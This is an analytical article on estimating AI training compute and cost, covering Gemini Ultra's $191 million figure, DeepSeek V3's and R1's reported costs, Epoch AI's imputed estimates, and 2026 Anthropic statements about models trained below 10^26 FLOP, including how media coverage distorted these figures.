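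The test scores also depend on how the test is run. Google advertised a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, just above the 89.8% of human experts. To get it, Google had the model work through each question 32 times. *Gemini 1.0*, a review of the launch, points out that in the usual set-up, where the model sees five sample questions and then answers once, Gemini Ultra did worse than GPT-4, whose published score was 86.4%. On the illustrative curve above, 90.04% implies three times as much compute as 86.4%, so the choice of set-up could change the estimate by at least a factor of three.

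### How the run came to cost $191 million

The $191.4 million estimate of Gemini Ultra's training cost first appeared in April 2024, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. The report put the model's compute at 50 billion petaFLOPs, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated the chip-hours and multiplied them by a cloud rental price, preferably the rate for a three-year commitment. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 126 million chip-hours, so the estimate works out at about $1.50 per chip-hour.

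Google runs its TPUs in its own data centres, so it paid no such rent. Stanford HAI warns in its appendix that true costs may differ for developers that bought their hardware. A few weeks later, many of the same researchers published a second estimate for the same training run, an amortised cost of $30 million, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

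Rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average in that study, but more than six times as high for Gemini Ultra. The difference depends on what a TPU costs Google, which has never sold one. Cottier and colleagues estimated $2,203 per chip from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the prices of comparable GPUs, and took the geometric mean, about $5,200. Their formula gives a similar total if the chips were two years old when training began:

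$5,176 × 1.64 for the server × 1.23 for the network = $10,400 per chip when new

$10,400 × 0.525 = $5,500 per chip after two years

126 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 = 14,400 chip-years

14,400 × $5,500 × 0.32 (the share of value lost per year) = $25 million

Electricity adds a little more. Cottier and colleagues think the true figures lie between 0.2 and 5 times their TPU estimates, which would be $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra.

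Whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 cost more depends on the costing method. By rental price, Gemini Ultra cost nearly two and a half times as much as GPT-4 ($191 million against $78 million), but by amortised cost it was cheaper ($30 million against $40 million). htxt's *Gemini Ultra cost way more to train than GPT-4* (2024) based its headline on the rental comparison. The article credited the data to the firm Stocklytics and described Google as "investing $191 million just on the training".

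Stanford's own report had already dropped some of the caution. Its list of highlights says that GPT-4 used "an estimated $78 million worth of compute", but that Gemini Ultra "cost $191 million for compute". Stanford HAI's *Inside New AI Index*, a news item about the report, called the figure Gemini's "price tag". Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) kept both "estimated" and "worth of compute". *AI Trends in Depth*, a newsletter summary, called GPT-3's cost an estimate but stated Gemini's $191.4 million as fact.

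Other publications changed what the number measures. Voronoi's *Google's Gemini Ultra Cost $191M to Develop*, a chart based on the Stanford report, presented the estimated cost of renting hardware for one training run as the cost of developing the model. A later Voronoi chart, *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*, gave $192 million from the report's 2025 edition and attributed a large part of it to research and development, which the estimate does not include. Cottier and colleagues estimated those costs separately and put research staff at 49% of Gemini Ultra's total development cost, which is a different figure from the $192 million.

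Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by More than 4,300% Since 2020* is unusual in giving both numbers, "between $30 million and $191 million". The two ends come from different definitions of cost, but readers will probably take the range for the uncertainty in one estimate.

### Working backwards from a remark about cost

Researchers calculated Gemini Ultra's training cost from the chips used. For some other models, an executive has mentioned the cost, and estimators have to work backwards to the compute. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, a French model, by combining a known training cost with the prices of the cloud company Scaleway.

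Less information is available about Anthropic's models. In January 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to rumours about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He called it a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train", said he wouldn't give an exact number, and denied that its training had involved a larger or more expensive model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* contrasted that cost with recent reports of billions.

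The remark about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached the public less directly, through Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. He had first described the model as part of a generation trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic contacted him, he added a note to *A new generation of AIs* saying the company had told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. TechCrunch reported Mollick's account in *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train*, but had not received confirmation from Anthropic when it published the article.

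Epoch AI used the cost remark to estimate that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its list doesn't include the assumptions behind the range, but ordinary assumptions reproduce it. The example below assumes that Anthropic used H100s.

| Input | Low case | High case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $30 million | $60 million | 2x |
| Price per chip-hour | $3 | $2 | 1.5x |
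| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7x |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s (16-bit) | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s (8-bit) | 2x |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10x |

Only the first row comes from the remark. The other three together add a factor of five in uncertainty, which would remain even if the budget were known exactly. Anthropic may also have used other chips, or counted its own hardware at less than market rental rates. Its statement that training the model took less than 10^26 FLOP is more informative than the price, because it rules out the top of the range without any assumptions.

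Epoch AI's list gives a single figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the geometric mean of the two ends. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it gives 3.6 × 10^25, estimated from test scores. That estimate agrees with Amodei's remark, but so would any figure from about 10^25 to 10^26. The list's notes on Claude Opus 4 give "around 1-4e25" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and use it as a starting point for the larger model's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less compute than the notes give, the estimate for Opus 4 is probably too high as well.

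### Newer models and reasoning models

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the compute of this year's. Amodei recalls that in 2020 his team estimated the gain at about 1.68x a year, and he guesses that it is now around 4x, though his guess may include better hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into one scale and finds gains that are faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes the view that 3x is too low, and a figure of a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in the cost of reaching a given score.

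Even at 3x a year, a curve one year out of date overestimates compute by a factor of three. That is more than the average error in Epoch AI's test, which did not measure this problem separately. Anthropic has described errors in the same direction. In December 2026 it said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

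Epoch AI did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated from scores, because newer models may need less compute for the same score. It still lists the model as probably above 10^25 FLOP, because it performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips. The performance comparison is weak evidence, since Google could have matched the older model with less compute. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is also imputed.

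Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a question at length before they answer, which takes extra compute each time someone uses them. This raises their benchmark scores without a larger original training run, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI therefore gives no number for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists them as above 10^25 FLOP because each was probably built on a large earlier model.

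Video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Users preferred the newer systems, and both companies had more than enough hardware, so Epoch AI lists them as above that level, again without a number. Such comparisons can be unreliable. The image generator Recraft V3 was near the top of the rankings in mid-2025, although its developer probably couldn't afford training on that scale.

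### Reusing imputed figures

Epoch AI warns researchers to leave imputed figures out of any study of how compute relates to test scores. Including them would make the study circular. An imputed model lies close to the curve because its compute was estimated from the curve, so it makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Studies of efficiency would have a similar problem. The method assumes that a closed model is about as efficient as the models on the curve, so calculating its efficiency from the imputed compute would just reproduce that assumption. The database records how Epoch AI estimated each model's compute, so researchers can filter these entries out if their copy of the data includes that column.

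Epoch AI calls the imputed figures "fairly speculative" but publishes them because scores carry some information when a developer reveals nothing else. How useful the figures are depends on the claim they are used to support. Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop off the list of models above 10^25 FLOP if its estimate were 1.6 times too high, a smaller error than the average in the test. GPT-4o's estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and even if that were five times too high or too low, the model would still have used more than 20 times GPT-3's compute and less than the estimates for Grok 4.

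## DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the amount of training text, the chip-hours and a cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, details that most of its competitors keep secret. V3 came out in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, followed on 20 January 2025. A week later NVIDIA's shares fell by about 17% in one day, as investors reacted to reports that DeepSeek had matched leading American models for less than $6 million. DeepSeek's figure was sound, but it covered only the chip time for V3's final training.

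### The calculation in the V3 report

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with American export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
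| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek probably did not pay this rent. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article, that the company mostly runs its own data centres. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that an H800 costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put V3's training cost at $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

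The pretraining hours also seem to have been calculated rather than logged. The report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported 2,664,000 hours. The total may therefore leave out any time lost to breakdowns, though DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

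DeepSeek said the cost excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The sentence before that calls the $5.576 million "our total training costs", so anyone who quoted only those words left out the exclusion. The excluded work was substantial. DeepSeek had tested much of V3's design in an earlier model, V2, and it used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning in post-training. The table has no row for training either model, or for salaries.

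### Checking the hours

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Operation counting offers a check, using the 37 billion parameters that V3 activates for each token out of 671 billion in total:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) = 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip

The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, which is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16. Utilisation during V3's training was therefore 35%, or 33% including the later stages' hours. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in the 8-bit format FP8, which doubles the rated speed. Measured against that speed, utilisation was 17%. Epoch AI got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800.

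DeepSeek's published chip-hours imply that its chips ran at a modest speed. If the company had hidden many hours, the implied speed would be unusually high. Meta's H100s reached 400 trillion FLOP/s when they trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, a slower format than FP8. If V3 had taken twice the published hours, its chips would have run at less than 9% of their maximum FP8 speed. Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were "if anything high" for such a model, and that the puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

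Traffic between chips is part of the answer. In most of its layers, V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, which are spread across different chips. Epoch AI estimated that one of the necessary transfers, repeated for every token and layer over the slower network, would take 11 days. All the transfers could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run, so DeepSeek had to run them at the same time as the computation and keep as much traffic as possible on faster links.

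V3 was cheap to train mainly because it has few active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 11 times as many, was trained on nearly the same amount of text, and took 11 times as many chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per chip-hour than DeepSeek does.

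Anyone can work out V3's parameter count from the model files that DeepSeek released, but these checks can't confirm DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens.

### From one run to a whole company

Patel and colleagues describe the "$6M" figure as the main headline in the last week of January 2025. People compared it with larger figures for the cost of other models and the budgets of whole companies, and concluded that AI companies had bought far more computing power than they needed.

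*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) puts V3's cost at a fiftieth of that of comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", which suggests about 5 to 10 times as much as V3.

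*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares the $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. The top of that range resembles the figure in Sam Altman's remark about GPT-4's cost, and his figure may include experiments and salaries. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two years before DeepSeek released V3, so some of the saving comes from progress across the field.

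Comparing DeepSeek's figure with company budgets was even less accurate. In the January 2025 essay where he gave the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Dario Amodei rejected the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Those billions also pay for research, staff, data centres and serving customers, whereas DeepSeek's figure is the price of using 2,048 chips for 57 days.

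Later copies of the figure changed other details. *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on getting language models to write long texts, contains a sample article that gives $5.58 million as the training cost of R1 instead of V3. The article then calls this a fraction of GPT-4's "development investment", although DeepSeek's figure excludes most development costs.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of AI-written research reports, includes a claim that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. Someone had apparently changed the K for thousands in DeepSeek's table to an M for millions. At $2 an hour, that many hours would cost $5.6 billion. An automated fact-checker caught the mistake but wrongly said that the $5.6 million was a community estimate and did not appear in DeepSeek's paper. *DeepResearchEval* lists the case among the checker's correct judgements.

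### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

Patel and colleagues said the $6 million headline figure was wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million.

Both estimates depend on how many chips DeepSeek had. Patel and colleagues believed that it had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They gave no source for these counts. The other 30,000 were presumably H20s, a much slower chip for the Chinese market, though the article mentions H20s only as orders. The article also corrects earlier claims that all 50,000 were H100s.

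DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had founded it, and the two companies used them for trading, serving customers, research and training. Training V3 took about 4% of the chips for less than two months. But the article's subtitle included the words "True Training Cost", and some news coverage presented the $1.6 billion as what DeepSeek had really spent on its model.

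The two figures are compatible. Suppose that the $1.6 billion and the $944 million cover four years, and that all 50,000 chips cost the same and are always in use:

($1.6 billion + $0.944 billion) ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 8,760 hours) = $1.45 per chip-hour

2.788 million hours × $1.45 = $4.0 million

If the chips were busy 70% of the time, each hour of use would cost $2.07, almost exactly what DeepSeek assumed. SemiAnalysis's much larger total is therefore not evidence that V3's final training run cost more than DeepSeek reported.

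The article is right that the $5.6 million leaves out most of the work behind V3, as DeepSeek itself had said. Two of its other objections are weaker. The figure includes $248,000 for the stages after pretraining, although the article says it covers only pretraining. A market rent would also normally cover the cost of owning the hardware, which the article says the figure leaves out.

Patel and colleagues also gave a more cautious figure in the article, saying they were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. This is a third of the server estimate, and it also covers spending by the company rather than the cost of a model.

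### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards good answers. The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no compute figures. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left the figures out deliberately because they would show that it had more chips than it admitted.

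DeepSeek published the numbers in September 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) again assumes $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. Patel and colleagues had suspected that it used far more chips.

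The $294,000 leaves out the cost of training V3's base model, which R1 was built on. Adding it brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times the published figure. The sample article's figure of $5.58 million for R1 is V3's cost, but it is still closer to R1's full training cost than $294,000 is. The table also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used A100s to train a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

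Before DeepSeek released these numbers, Epoch AI had estimated the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, 3.4 times too high. It had worked out the compute for R1-Zero from the number of training steps, the questions per step, the answers per question and the length of each answer:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI took its figures of 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each from DeepSeek's earlier work, and called them the biggest source of uncertainty. The revised paper describes a similar experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model that used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers per step rather than 65,536. If R1-Zero used the same settings, Epoch AI's compute estimate was 128 times too high. But its cost estimate was only five times too high, so the chips would have run at just over 1% of their peak BF16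 speed, far below the utilisation Epoch AI assumed. These two large errors would have mostly cancelled out in the cost estimate, so a reader who judged the compute estimate by the cost would have trusted it too much.

The Chinese company MiniMax published a similar partial cost for its M1 model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists M1's $0.53 million in the same column of a cost table as V3's $5.576 million. The table labels the smaller figure as the reinforcement learning stage, which took three weeks on 512 H800s, and notes that MiniMax had also continued pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens. Given M1's 46 billion active parameters, that pretraining took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and would add $3.4 million at V3's cost per FLOP. An official who compared only the dollar figures would conclude that M1 cost a tenth as much as V3.

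### How much compute goes to final runs

DeepSeek has not published its spending on research and experiments, but there is some evidence from other companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released.

The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

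The $500 million estimate depends mainly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, and using the highest values gives $1.2 billion. Even the higher cost would be only a quarter of the R&D total, so the conclusion that most of the compute went elsewhere is more certain than the 10% figure.

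Denain and Wu later repeated the analysis for MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, which had both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

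The spending totals for the Chinese companies come from the companies themselves, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the R&D total still includes work on them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total leaves out computers the company owns.

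The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour during experiments, which involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs.

If DeepSeek's split was similar, V3's $5.6 million would correspond to between $25 million and $58 million of R&D compute. This range is rough because the percentages cover all the models a company released in a year, and a company that learns from its competitors may need fewer experiments. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies a much larger budget, $636 million a year when spread over four years. V3's final training would be less than 1% of one year's cost. Either DeepSeek and High-Flyer used most of those chips for other things, many of the chips arrived after V3, or the estimate of 50,000 chips was too high.

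OpenAI's 2024 split may also be out of date. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly seven times what it spent on compute for R&D and serving customers in 2024.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its AI R&D compute and that work led by AI took 12%. Neither percentage gives the share for final training runs. Both cover only 13 to 20 July, and a single week could fall during a large training run or between two. The headline of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) implies that the figure covers the whole month, though the article gives the correct dates.

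The 12%, which measures compute, is also easy to confuse with the same publication's figure for the share of R&D work that Claude led in August. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), puts that share at 26%.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. R&D compute therefore cost more than $4.4 billion in six months, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on it in all of 2024. An outsider would also need the training compute of the Claude models to work out how much of this went to final training runs.

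## Claude in 2026 and Anthropic's statement about its compute

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. He gave no figure for any single model.

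The limit he named, 10^26 FLOP, is nearly five times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute and 2.6 times Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. On H100s running in BF16 at 40% utilisation, it would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Laws in California and New York also use 10^26 as a compute threshold.

Other writers changed the claim within a day. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site, reports McCandlish's words correctly, but a subheading says that most frontier Claude models stayed below 10^26. backslashN (2026) made the same change in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writing that the limit held for "their frontier models, for the most part". McCandlish's "most" referred to all of the year's releases, including the small, cheap ones, and he claimed only that some frontier models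 were below the limit.

The difference matters because backslashN then concluded that international agreements based on monitoring large amounts of compute might already be too late. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of model sizes and training compute on the same forum, replied that under the original wording, Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute.

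### Kaplan's explanation

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a longer article on the same day. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits the 10^26 figure to him instead of McCandlish. The two men are listed first on the 2020 paper behind the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token. That paper's main finding was that a language model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. But this relationship describes one way of training, and better methods need less compute for the same result.

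According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier with single training runs below 10^26 FLOP, without slowing its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

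In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training (lower is better). The table combines some of these values with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
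|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher than 3.5 Sonnet with the same pretraining loss, so the gain came from later training. Opus models have a smaller pretrained base than Fable models, yet a month after Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 did better on both measures.

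These numbers fit Kaplan's explanation but can't confirm it, because his charts plot loss against time, not compute. A reader would need each model's training compute, which Anthropic has not disclosed, to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs.

Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scores 137 on the AECI against o3's 149. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This compute comparison is also an outside estimate, though Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

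### Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4

Epoch AI puts the training compute of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate Speculative. It starts from a figure of 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4, which may be a scaled-up version of that model, is listed at 5 × 10^25. Because Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnets, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Opus 4 took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet, and suggests that it may be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. From these comparisons, Epoch AI derives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

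The estimate uses no parameter count, number of chips or price for Opus 4 itself. The same list gives the two comparison models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, 6.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a sevenfold difference. The published 1.5 × 10^26 is towards the top of Epoch's range, whose geometric mean is 10^26.

Anthropic had given outsiders some reason to expect a large model. In March 2025, by Ethan Mollick's account, it told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that "future models will be much bigger". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes this account. But by Epoch's figure for 3.7 Sonnet, a later model could use nearly three times as much compute and still stay below 10^26 FLOP.

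McCandlish's statement makes the estimate for Opus 4 look high but doesn't refute it, because the statement covers only models released in 2026. If later, better Opus models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4 could have taken 1.5 × 10^26 only if Anthropic cut its training compute afterwards. OpenAI apparently did that between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Anthropic may have too. Anthropic lowered the price of Opus by two-thirds with version 4.5, which would fit a move to a smaller model. Even if Opus 4 took only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's figure would be about double the true value, a small error for an estimate labelled Speculative.

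### Nesov's estimate and how he revised it

Nesov had guessed that the first training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 650 billion active parameters, eight times as many in total, and 120 training tokens for each active parameter. Operation counting then gives

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

He also assumed that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for the run and trained in FP8, at twice the speed of BF16. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need about 88 days:

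50,000 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 88 × 86,400 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the statement, Nesov concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably stayed below 10^26, and possibly Opus 5 as well. That required a cut of more than a factor of three. He used a factor of four and considered two ways to reach it.

One was to shrink the model. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model half the size also trains on half as many tokens, so its training compute falls to a quarter. But the model's size also had to fit Nesov's estimate of what each token costs to produce, which he had based on Anthropic's prices and gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models). That cost rises with the number of active parameters and falls with the utilisation of the chips that answer users' requests. A model half the size would cost too little per token to match his estimate unless utilisation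 were about 0.3 instead of the 0.6 to 0.7 he had assumed.

He preferred to change several assumptions by smaller amounts:

| Assumption | First guess | Smaller model only | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 325 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens (calculated) | 78 trillion | 39 trillion | 27 trillion |
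| Utilisation when serving users | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | Not stated | BF16 |
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | Not stated | 25,000 |
| Training compute (calculated) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The revised guess is consistent, since the operation count and the hardware count both give about a quarter of the original compute. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the number of operations. The smaller model cuts it by another factor of 2.1, because operations grow with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. Half as many chips running at half the speed also do a quarter of the work in the same 88 days. The cost of serving users stays about the same, since 450 divided by 0.4 is within about 12% of 650 divided by 0.65.

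But Nesov had only one new fact, an upper limit on compute, and at least five uncertain inputs, so many other combinations would satisfy the limit. Anthropic could have kept the 650 billion active parameters and trained on 39 tokens per parameter. It could have kept 120 tokens per parameter and used about 370 billion active parameters. Or it could have kept all 50,000 chips, trained in BF16 and stopped after 58 days. Changing the number format alone would only have halved the first guess to 1.5 × 10^26, which is still over the limit.

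A smaller model would be cheaper to run, fewer tokens would mean that Anthropic needed less data, and fewer chips or a shorter run would have left more computing power for experiments. McCandlish's statement doesn't indicate which of these versions is right. Anyone who quotes 450 billion active parameters for Opus is repeating a number that Nesov chose to fit the statement's limit on compute, and the statement didn't mention Opus.

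机器之心 reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov has also lowered his forecast for this model's training compute, from the 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8 he had expected for a 2027 frontier model to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16, again a factor of four less.

### Models that may have used more

McCandlish's "most" depends on what counts as one model. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within a few months, and Nesov suspects that 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with more pretraining. The three releases may therefore count as only one large model if models are counted by pretrained base. Either way, a small model such as Haiku 5.5 counts as much as a Fable model, so most of the year's releases could be below 10^26 FLOP even if every Fable model was above it.

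The phrase about pushing the frontier only partly narrows down which models McCandlish meant. Opus 5.5 is an obvious candidate because it scored higher on Anthropic's own index than the two Fables before it, but Nesov thinks it probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If he is right, McCandlish must have meant earlier models, which were at the frontier when they came out but have since fallen well behind.

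Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 is a supposition. He estimates that the pretraining improvements that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so repeating Fable 5 with them would take about 10^26 FLOP. On those numbers, the limit is roughly the compute needed to match a strong model from the middle of the year, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

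The statement covers only released models, so it excludes Anthropic's strongest ones. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gain than from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Its training compute could be above or below 10^26.

### What the total includes

How much a limit of 10^26 FLOP rules out depends on the counting rules, and McCandlish gave none in the post. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This makes the claim much stronger than a limit on pretraining alone, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

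Kaplan's remark that reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute is compatible with this. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心, and it can use far more compute to test them than it uses for the one run that produces a released model.

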